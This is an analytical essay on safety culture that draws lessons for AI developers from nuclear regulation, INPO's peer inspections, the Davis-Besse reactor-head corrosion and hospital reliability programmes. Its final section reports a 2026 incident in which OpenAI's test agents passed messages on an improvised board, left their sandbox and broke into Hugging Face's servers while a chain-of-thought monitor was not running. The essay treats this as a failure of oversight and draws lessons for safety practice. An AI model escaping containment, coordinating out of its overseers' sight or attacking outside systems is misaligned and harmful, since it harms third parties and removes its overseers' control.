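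The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that the NRC could never consider cost in backfitting. The NRC replied that it ignored cost when making a plant meet the standard, but could consider it when deciding whether to make the standard stricter. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected both positions and found two levels of protection in the Act. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must impose it on every plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". The NRC may also require more than adequate protection, and may weigh cost as strictly as it likes when deciding whether to do so.

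Suppose the NRC is deciding whether to require a second backup pump that would cost $20 million per plant. If plants need the pump for adequate protection, every plant has to install it, and a company that can't afford the pump can't run the plant. If plants are already adequately protected, the NRC can still require the pump, but it may first ask whether the extra safety is worth $20 million.

The court relied partly on a 1973 decision in which the regulator held that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The Supreme Court had held in 1961 that a company builds a reactor at its own risk, so the money it has already spent can't count in favour of a licence. Under rules like these, an AI developer could not justify a training run by the cures its model might discover or the billions it had already invested.

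One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join the discussion of adequate protection because he thought the two sides did not really disagree about it. But the NRC adopted the court's distinction. According to the NRC's guidance, its amended rule of 1988 does not allow the agency to consider cost when "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection. The court upheld that rule in July 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

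Like Arnold's idea of adequacy, the legal standard is a threshold for one dangerous activity, and strengths elsewhere can't make up for falling short of it. The standard still allows some risk. The Act doesn't specify how much, and the court left that decision to the NRC. So although officials can't openly reject a safeguard because it is too expensive, an official worried about the expense can still conclude that the risk is small enough.

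The legal minimum also covers some things better than others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) points out that the NRC does not directly assess plants' safety culture. Poor safety culture was among the main failings at Three Mile Island, and safety culture became a large part of INPO's work.

### Inspection by peers

In 2010 INPO's members were the 26 companies that ran America's 104 reactors, on 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third of the team were INPO's own inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third joined for that one inspection, though never from the company being inspected. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They examined how the plant investigated its own mistakes, and observed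 its operators in a simulator. INPO does not write its reports as checklists, because it does not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

INPO then grades each plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president privately reads out the grades to the chief executives of all the companies.

| Grade | Share of sites, around 2010 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulates the plant at a dinner for the whole conference |
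| 2 | 40 to 50% | The grade stays private |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | The grade stays private, and the chief executive of a plant with a 4 has to explain it on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down |

A former chief nuclear officer compared a grade of 1 to winning an Academy Award. Michael Morris, who chaired a company with a nuclear plant, thought chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A plant manager can explain away a poor report to a boss who knows little about reactors. The boss will find it much harder to explain the report away to 25 people who run reactors and may offer to lend staff to fix the problem.

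Grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Plant owners insure against damage and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own. Its staff may read the grades at INPO but may not take copies, and the insurer charges lower premiums for plants with the best grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight. No company had left by the time of the Deepwater Horizon inquiry, which thought that if one did, the insurer's board would soon discuss withdrawing its cover.

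When INPO's inspectors learn something useful to other plants, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant where they found it. Nobody had shared Kelly's memo with other plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, says industry officials remembered each company before Three Mile Island as an "island unto itself". INPO also evaluates and accredits each company's training programmes every two years.

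All this cost $99 million in 2010, or about $950,000 per reactor. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which government inspectorates often can't afford to do, so it can recruit people who know as much as those they inspect.

INPO's authority was uncertain until it was established by the case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, which also showed how much INPO needed the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but it could not stop the plant by itself, and the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, then submitted a plan for restarting it. INPO convened a panel of other nuclear executives, which condemned the plan and criticised the company's management so harshly that several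 top executives lost their jobs.

The industry's performance improved greatly over these years. American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal. The Oil Spill Commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer and that "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their 1980s level.

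It is hard to tell how much of this INPO achieved, because over the same period the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience and learned to run plants for longer between refuelling. A fall in emergency shutdowns suggests that fewer things are going wrong, but the time a reactor spends running measures production. A company can increase that time in the short term by postponing an inspection that would require a shutdown, as Davis-Besse's owner did in 2001.

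### The hole in the reactor head

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle in the steel cap bolted to the top of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. Next to it they found a hole the size of a pineapple, where acid had eaten through more than six and a half inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it was never designed to withstand the pressure. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of Congress.

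The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boron to help control the nuclear reaction. It had leaked through cracks in the nozzle. Engineers expected leaking water to turn to steam and leave dry crystals, which do little damage to steel. But tests had shown that a wet solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year. At that rate it would need only about 20 months to get through the head:

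6.63 inches ÷ 4 inches a year ≈ 1.7 years

Davis-Besse's previous refuelling shutdown had been in April 2000, 22 months before this one. A leak could therefore have started just after one inspection and reached the lining before the next. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC team found evidence of corrosion from at least as early as 1998, so the actual corrosion was probably slower and people had more time to notice it.

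The danger had also been known for years. A French plant had found cracked nozzles in 1991. Two years later, American plant owners told the NRC that if acid attacked a reactor head, staff would see the deposits during regular inspections long before the damage became serious, and the NRC agreed. The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the agency had never independently checked how well plants carried out those inspections. Some NRC staff knew about the corrosion tests, but the results had not spread through the agency.

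The NRC later told FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, that the plant had a programme for cleaning and inspecting the reactor vessel head but did not carry it out effectively. Staff left deposits in place and did not recognise the signs of corrosion beneath them. This was normalisation of deviance. Other joints near the head also leaked at plants of this design, so acid on the head did not alarm staff.

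The NRC's inspectors at the plant saw some of the same signs. During the refuelling in 2000, one saw evidence of rust and acid on the reactor head. Acid deposits had also clogged the plant's air monitors. The inspectors did not know what these signs could mean and did not fully report them to colleagues, some of whom might have known. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", and so inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions about it. Such a rating can be hard to lose, because fewer inspections will find fewer reasons to lower it.

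In spring 2001 inspectors found a more dangerous type of crack at Oconee, a South Carolina plant with reactors from the same manufacturer. The NRC asked the owners of similar plants either to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or to explain why they could safely wait. By the end of November inspectors had found cracks at every other plant of that make. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

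On paper, this was a better arrangement than NASA's on the night before Challenger's last flight, because the company had to show that it was safe to continue. But the NRC accepted the company's case although no one had looked at the nozzles. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so its staff borrowed guidance for changing a licence and did not always follow it. They took more than a year to give a written reason for the decision. They underestimated the risk, and even their estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted.

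The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown, but the NRC's chairman rejected that finding. If the inspector general was right, cost had influenced a judgement about adequate protection fourteen years after the court excluded it from such judgements. This could have happened without any official saying that the inspection was too expensive, because the staff only had to accept that six more weeks of operation would be safe.

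INPO's inspectors also had chances to notice the corrosion. If they kept to a two-year schedule, at least one team visited Davis-Besse between 1998 and the discovery of the hole. INPO tells only chief executives and site managers what its teams conclude, so an outsider can't easily find out whether the inspectors missed the deposits, or reported them and saw nothing done. The NRC's task force blamed the plant, the wider industry and the NRC itself for failing to follow up what other plants had learned about leaks and corrosion. Spreading such lessons was one of INPO's main purposes. Unlike the 1977 warning, which failed because operators never received it, information about acid leaks had circulated in the industry for years by 2002, but people at Davis-Besse did not apply it to the deposits in front of them.

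Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company agreed to change the plant's safety culture before restarting it, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. But in 2004 GAO reported that the NRC still had no plans to improve how it detected early signs of decline, decided whether to shut down a plant, or checked that its responses to past incidents had worked. The NRC disagreed that it needed new guidance on shutdowns or more ways to spot problems early.

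### Private grades and public trust

INPO's defenders think confidentiality improves its inspections. A plant manager is more likely to show visitors a recurring fault if it won't appear in the newspapers, and a visiting engineer is more likely to criticise colleagues bluntly in a report only a few people will read. Chief executives can discuss one another's failures without helping anyone sue. This argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the industry. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, and its former chairman, Zack Pate, made the case to the Deepwater Horizon inquiry, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

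The public knows less in exchange for that candour. In 2001, someone living near Davis-Besse could learn that the regulator thought well of the plant's owner but could not see INPO's grade, which the insurer could see. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and informs it about serious problems at particular plants, so the grades are not the public's only protection. The Deepwater Horizon inquiry reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether an organisation can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it. Without the grades, outsiders can't settle that argument or even check whether plants with poor grades go on to have more accidents and near misses. INPO could make that check possible by publishing its grades after about ten years, when they would embarrass few people still in their jobs.

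Peer pressure works in this industry partly because an accident at one plant hurts the owners of all the others, so a chief executive who demands that another company repair its plant is also protecting his own. Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, owners had good reason to fear that another bad accident would close every reactor in the country. They also share the cost of compensating victims. Under the Price-Anderson Act, once a damaged plant has used up its own liability insurance, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute.

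This shared interest would probably not be enough without the NRC, which can take away a plant's licence. The Oil Spill Commission wanted an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but only as a supplement to government regulation. As one example of what can happen when an industry polices itself alone, it cited the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in 2004 to let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

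The other example involved electric utilities, which had opposed regulation of the toxic ash from their coal-fired power stations and promised to manage it under a voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority gave way in eastern Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority was also running nuclear reactors at the time, which INPO and the NRC both inspected.

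## Hospitals that tried to become highly reliable

The US Navy and the nuclear industry built their safety systems for work that everyone knew was exceptionally dangerous. Hospitals have tried to adopt the same habits in their existing work. Researchers have counted infections and deaths before and after these efforts, sometimes in hundreds of units, so hospitals provide some of the best figures on whether an ordinary organisation can become reliable and how long that takes. In *High-Reliability Health Care*, Chassin and Loeb (2013) wrote that no hospital or health system had yet achieved consistent excellence throughout, and that hospitals had so many problems to fix that they suffered from "project fatigue". Both worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

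### Nine years at Genesis

Arnold's estimate that changing a culture takes about eight years came from Genesis Health System, an Iowa company serving five hospitals. *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) describes its programme. Genesis introduced safety rounds, oversight teams, short safety meetings called huddles, safety coaches and training. It recognised staff who caught an error in time, and it adopted a "red rule", which in hospitals usually means a rule that nobody may break.

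Genesis judged the programme by its rate of serious safety events. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* quotes a definition of such an event as "a deviation from the standard of care that reaches the patient" and causes more than minor or minimal temporary harm. Giving a patient the wrong drug and damaging her kidneys would count, but not if a nurse noticed the wrong drug in time, nor would a death despite correct care. The rate fell steadily to zero over nine years.

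An event entered the total only if someone reported an unusual occurrence, a risk specialist recognised possible harm and asked for an investigation, the chief medical officer took it up, and a committee evaluated the case. Genesis had no formal process for training doctors to report, so doctors mostly told nurses, who filed the reports for them. If each of the four steps picks up 90 per cent of the real events that reach it, the total includes 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of them. If people grow tired of the system and each step picks up only 70 per cent, the total includes 0.7⁴ ≈ 24 per cent. The published rate would fall by almost two-thirds although patients were suffering just as much harm.

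There is no sign that this happened at Genesis. Staff recorded more "safety success stories" over the same years, which suggests they were still paying attention, and a campaign to encourage reporting would normally raise the count. But Genesis decided what counted as a departure from good care, and four of the paper's five authors worked there. They also compared the company only with its own past, while American hospitals in general were getting safer. *Preventing bloodstream infections* (2011) reports, for example, that the number of intensive-care patients infected through a tube in a large vein fell by 63 per cent between 2001 and 2009.

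Other companies report similar successes with the same kind of measure. Community Health Systems, in Tennessee, has cut its rate of serious safety events by 89 per cent since 2013, according to AONL's *Community Health Systems decreases adverse events*. More reports like this would add little evidence, because they could all share the weaknesses of the Genesis figures.

Arnold later wrote that he assumed the graph was "exaggerated and confused", but that it still seemed to suggest a minimum time for such a change. Even that is doubtful, because if changes in reporting produced part of the decline, the graph can't show how long the real improvement took or how large it was.

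### Michigan's intensive care units

Infections are easier to count than departures from good care. Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central line into a large vein to deliver drugs, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Hospitals measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and a patient who has a line for ten days counts as ten catheter-days.

In the Keystone project, more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, worked on five practices. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, cover the patient and themselves with full sterile barriers, insert the central line below the collarbone where possible, and remove it as soon as the patient no longer needed it. The units got a checklist, a trolley stocked with the right equipment, and a programme meant to change how doctors and nurses worked together.

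*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) compared infection rates before, during and up to 18 months after the change. The median unit went from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to none within three months, according to a summary for health professionals, *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by the end of the follow-up. A median of zero means that at least half the units had no infections in a given three months, while others still had enough to keep the mean at 1.4.

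The study had no control group, but later research partly supports its result. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell in the Keystone group relative to the others, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The paper also cites a trial elsewhere that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme and found that those using it improved faster than the general trend. The Michigan programme therefore probably prevented infections, although the before-and-after figures may overstate how many.

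### England's attempt to repeat it

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran a programme called Matching Michigan from April 2009 to March 2011. More than 200 intensive care units joined in four successive groups. The first group of adult units had 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start, and by the end the rate across all adult units was 1.48, close to Michigan's 1.4.

Because the groups joined in stages, researchers could also track units that had not started yet. Each new group began at about the infection rate the previous group had reached after its training, so units waiting to join had been improving just as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace. If the organisers had measured only the first and last months, they would have reported a 60 per cent fall and presumably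 attributed it to the programme.

The comparison is imperfect because units in the waiting groups knew the programme was coming and could have started early. If they did, the programme had a larger effect than the figures show. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, units also varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections, and in 2011 the country set up a standard surveillance programme in response.

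Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours watching staff at work in 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the 17 had transformed its practice because of the programme, and five had used it to strengthen work already under way. In the other eleven, staff said it had made little difference, and the most visible change was often a new system for collecting data.

Many of those eleven units were already doing most of what the programme asked. The Department of Health had promoted nearly the same practices since 2007. One consultant thought the only new requirement was to wear a hat, and someone in another unit crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

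Other units filled in the checklist without changing how they worked. It was meant to be used while a doctor inserted the line, so that someone could notice a missed step in time. Only eight of the 17 units recognised this, and only two consistently used it that way. Some filled it in afterwards as a record. A junior doctor described inserting lines "with just a pair of gloves" because that was how the consultant did it and objecting would have made the day miserable. In one hospital, executives sent e-mails asking why the unit had not submitted its data. A senior nurse said staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how they put the lines in.

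Good results could also mislead a unit. In any given month, almost two-thirds of the units reported no infections. Suppose a unit has 180 catheter-days a month and an infection rate of 3.7 per 1,000, the average in the first group before training. It should expect 0.67 infections a month, and if they occur independently the chance of a month with none is

e^(−0.67) ≈ 0.51

This unit would have a clean month about half the time even if it did not improve. The researchers found that some units took low rates as proof that they had nothing to change, while others decided that high rates meant the data must be wrong.

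The unit that did transform itself also had a high infection rate, and its staff were shocked because they believed the figure. A young consultant built a team of doctors and nurses and had a senior nurse watch every insertion and interrupt if the doctor broke sterile technique. The infection rate fell to zero. This limited form of stop-work authority worked because the consultants, who had the most power in the unit, submitted to it too, which showed junior staff that it applied to everyone.

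In Michigan, units began with six weeks of weekly teleconferences and then met every six months at workshops lasting up to two days. In England, staff from different units attended two training events and never met again. They also tended to see the programme as one more order from the government, whereas Michigan's came from a respected university and the state's hospital association. These differences may explain why fewer English units embraced it. But nobody had made similar observations in Michigan, so the usual account of why the original programme worked is a reconstruction. Julian Bion, one of the English researchers, had also been the English programme's senior clinical lead, though his paper is critical of it.

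### The surgical checklist

Surgeons had a similar experience with a checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Each time, the team confirms a few basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether any sponges are missing.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a surgical checklist. The study followed about 3,700 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,950 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Hospitals in many countries then adopted the checklist, and Ontario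 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared three months before and three months after adoption in 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the items on the checklist without carrying them out. England's experience with the central-line checklist makes this plausible. The Ontario data can't show whether it happened, because the study relied on the hospitals' own reports, and all of them reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. That leaves no way to separate the hospitals that used it properly from those that did not.

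Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent. In the four richer cities of the original study, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Most of the benefit appeared in the poorer cities, where hospitals were more likely to lack something basic.

The original result may itself have been too good. It depended on fewer than 90 deaths altogether, in a handful of hospitals with no control group. Researchers there recorded whether each patient received six safety measures, such as antibiotics at the right time, and the share who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. If the whole benefit had gone to those extra 23 per cent of patients, their risk of death would have had to fall by about three percentage points:

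0.7 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 3

The average patient's risk of death had been only 1.5 per cent. Some of the other patients must have received more of the measures than before, and talking through the operation may have helped in ways nobody recorded. Still, the six measures alone seem unlikely to have halved the deaths.

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a rise of about 3 per cent. That excludes anything like the original halving but allows for a 10 per cent reduction, which would have saved nearly 80 people in three months. A government can require a checklist fairly quickly, but the Ontario figures give it little reason to expect the results of the hospitals that first tried it.

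### Programmes for whole hospitals

Infection projects and surgical checklists deal with one procedure at a time. Arnold's argument needs something larger, an organisation that is reliable in general. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies published since 2016 on hospitals that had adopted high-reliability principles. They found 3,305 records, of which only eleven met their criteria. Four of the eleven measured serious harm to patients across whole hospitals:

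| Hospitals | How researchers made the comparison | What happened to serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 American children's hospitals, 2012–2015 | Before and after | Serious safety events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days |
| Truman VA Medical Center, 2016–2018 | Before and after, in one hospital | No significant change |
| 25 American children's hospitals, 2014–2015 | Survey scores for reliability against harm in the same period | No significant link with the overall score |
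| 18 hospitals of the Veterans Health Administration (VA), from 2019 | Against 121 other VA hospitals | No significant difference |

Morales and colleagues conclude that the principles improve patient safety, which is more than these results support. Their discussion counts Truman among the hospitals where serious events fell, but their table reports no change there. They did not assess the quality of the studies, which is normal for this type of review, so readers have to judge it themselves.

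Truman was the VA's pilot site. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes its three-year programme, which included daily walk-rounds by leaders, an annual safety survey, and training in investigating accidents. Afterwards, staff reported 382 minor events per 10,000 patients, up from 241. Reports of near misses that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42. The fall could mean that the hospital had become safer, or that staff were noticing fewer of these near misses. The rise in reports of minor events supports the first explanation, but the rate of actual serious events did not confirm it.

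The national VA programme gives the best comparison, though still a poor one. The first 18 hospitals improved more than the rest on survey questions about teamwork, fair treatment after mistakes and openness about errors, and they reported more events. Recorded adverse events rose slightly there and fell elsewhere, perhaps because staff were reporting more. But Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, explain that 54 of the other hospitals began the same programme in 2020 and the remaining 67 in 2021. For most of the study, early starters were compared with later ones, which would hide much of any benefit.

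Another VA study, *Implementation of High Reliability Organization Principles in a Nationally Integrated Healthcare System* (Axon and Ward, 2026), used the records of 723,290 employees at 125 medical centres to examine whether the programme helped to keep staff. Turnover had been rising and began to fall after the programme started, but Axon and Ward call the effect temporary and modest. An average centre, with 3,056 employees, kept about 24 more of them a year. The study covered January 2018 to June 2024, so the pandemic could easily have affected the trend.

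Serious events are also too rare for most hospitals to learn much from their own totals. Take a hospital with 100,000 patient-days a year, or about 275 occupied beds. At the rates in the children's hospitals, it would expect 7.7 serious events a year before the programme and 5.2 afterwards. If events occur independently, the difference between two such years would typically vary by about

√(7.7 + 5.2) ≈ 3.6

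The real improvement is only 2.5 events a year, so the hospital could easily see no change, or even an increase. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen, it would usually need about eight years of records from before the programme and eight from after. The children's hospitals could detect the improvement in three years because they pooled their figures. An AI developer has only a few serious incidents to count, so it would need to share records with other companies or rely mostly on leading indicators.

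### Culture and process

Arnold thinks reliability is more a matter of culture than of process. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) appears to support him. The study compared 25 children's hospitals' ratings of their own leadership, safety culture and process improvement with a count of infections, falls, drug errors and other harm. For each extra point on the culture score, a hospital had 37 per cent lower odds of being in a worse quarter for harm. Leadership and process scores had no significant link with harm.

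This is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers tested four scores, including the overall one. If none were related to harm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent. The estimate for process was also in the same direction as the one for culture, with a margin of error from a 59 per cent reduction in the odds of harm to a 28 per cent increase. With only 25 hospitals, the study can't show that culture matters more than process.

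The infection projects suggest that some safety practices depend on culture more than others. Chlorhexidine kills bacteria whatever the doctor thinks of the safety programme, and many English units kept infections low without doing much of the cultural work. Culture mattered when a junior doctor saw a consultant skip a step and had to decide whether to speak up. Culture scores improved at the VA hospitals, but the hospitals had no demonstrated advantage in serious harm, so a good survey result isn't evidence that people are following the right practices.

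An AI developer that requires a safety review before every large training run could therefore learn more by watching the reviews than by counting completed forms. An observer from another team could sit in on a random sample and record whether the reviewers had read the test results, whether anyone raised a doubt, and what happened next. The most senior researchers should be among the first people observed, as in the transformed English unit.

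### Years of change and months of progress

The hospitals changed at very different speeds. Michigan's median infection rate reached zero in three months, though the mean took well over a year to reach 1.4. The children's hospitals cut serious events by about a third in three years. Genesis took nine years, by its own figures. The gains may not last without more work. Sentara Healthcare, a 12-hospital company in Virginia, had to refresh its safety culture after 15 years of effort and growth, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sentara Healthcare’s Continuing Journey to High Reliability* (2022).

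Hospitals got fast results when they worked on one procedure, already knew what prevented the harm, and could count their failures every month or quarter. AI developers seldom have all of these advantages. They can come close with narrow tasks, such as halting a training run or answering an alert from a monitoring system, because staff can practise these every week and time themselves. A company could reasonably expect to get good at such tasks within months. The hospital studies provide no evidence that it could change how several thousand people think about risk that quickly.

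In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Arnold compared his eight-year figure with a forecast by Shane Legg of DeepMind, who gave even odds of AGI by 2030. A company that started when Arnold published his essay in March 2023 would finish in 2031. The Genesis graph is too weak to support the exact figure, but the problem would remain even if the programme were much shorter. If a company releases a stronger model every six months, a three-year programme will span six of them. The English units dealt with the same tubes and bacteria throughout their programme, but an AI developer may find that the practices its staff have just mastered no longer suit the model they are working on.

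A hospital has to keep treating patients while it improves. An AI developer, however, chooses when to train its next model, so it can wait until observers have seen the necessary practices work.

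## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped much of its most advanced training in 2026. The first pause followed an accident in July, when AI agents (models that work through tasks by themselves, using software tools) left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets. The agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI's staff had seen models getting onto the internet without permission more than six weeks earlier, and they had several chances to stop the tests.

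### The warnings before the break-in

Most public information about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which its task did not allow | Training continued |
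| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages | The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | A shared internal service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The leaders of the response did not yet see what the agents' messages meant | Staff restarted the cybersecurity tests |
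| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A second alert led back to ExploitGym | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen passwords found by the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face knew that an AI system was responsible for the break-in when it disclosed it on 16 July, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the models involved were its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. That first statement described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the warnings of May and June. Fortune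 (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date.

People at OpenAI twice had the crucial information and did not act on it. A team saw the agents' messages in late May, and responders saw them again on 27 June. Eight days later, the leaders handling the crash did not know the message board existed. Either nobody passed the information on or it was lost before it reached them, as Joseph Kelly's memo was at the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox.

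The advice of 27 June is harder to judge. Models in ExploitGym have to attack software, so an alert that looks like an attack would not seem strange during the test. Responders who expect such alerts can easily come to treat them as harmless, which is how normalisation of deviance begins. OpenAI has not shown that the responders reasoned this way, but it would explain why competent people found what was causing the alert and then left it running.

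A simple rule shows why stopping may have been right even if the alert was probably harmless. Let *C* be the cost of halting the test, *H* the harm if agents break out, and *p* the chance that they will. Halting is worth the cost when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

Suppose, for illustration, that a halt costs $1 million and a break-in does $200 million of damage. Staff should stop whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.5 per cent, so a responder who was 99 per cent sure nothing was wrong should still have stopped the test. Asking "do we have to stop?" encourages people to look for proof of danger, which NASA's managers also demanded before Challenger's last flight.

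The early July repairs addressed the weaknesses that the agents had used. But the tests resumed with the same research model, which still tended to look for ways out when it got stuck. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July, the day after the restart, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later.

### Less supervision where the danger was greatest

OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and flags signs of misbehaviour. It ran on many of the most advanced training runs and on most of the coding agents that staff used, but not on these tests. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. It had a good reason, because a test can't measure the most a model can do if the model refuses to try. But removing those safeguards made containment and supervision more important,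 and these tests had less supervision than the company's everyday coding.

The missing safeguards probably mattered a great deal. After the accident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI called some of these experiments preliminary, and designed them already knowing which behaviour to look for.

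A leading indicator was also available. Before the accident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in, 93 per cent came from those 198. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to end up on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task kept trying, and some began looking for the answers elsewhere. Nobody could have known this ratio in advance, but staff could have counted the unsolved tasks from the earlier results. In May, an agent given an impossible task during training had also tried to get out of its environment. Staff could have removed the hopeless tasks or watched the agents working on them more closely.

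### OpenAI's verdict on the missed signals

OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and in the technical report published the same day that they "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI admitted that somebody or some procedure failed, whereas "could" means only that a different outcome was possible. The company also stated in the blog post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings contributed to the accident.

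The technical report calls the accident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them may have been both. But agents had been passing messages and getting onto the internet since May, so the combination was most unexpected to people who did not know about that earlier activity.

Only about one of the report's 38 pages deals with who should raise the alarm and who can stop a run, and most of that page describes plans. OpenAI says it will identify which teams must respond, and it is developing triggers for escalating a concern. It was still reviewing how its own practices had shaped the response. The Rogers Commission published testimony about who said what on the night before Challenger's launch. Without a similar account of 27 June, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff lacked information, authority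 or a reason to use that authority.

OpenAI's main technical reassurance is its claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors after the accident, using what it had learned about these particular behaviours, so detecting this incident is an easier test than detecting an unfamiliar one. A security tool also alerted people two weeks before the break-in and the accident still happened, so an earlier warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

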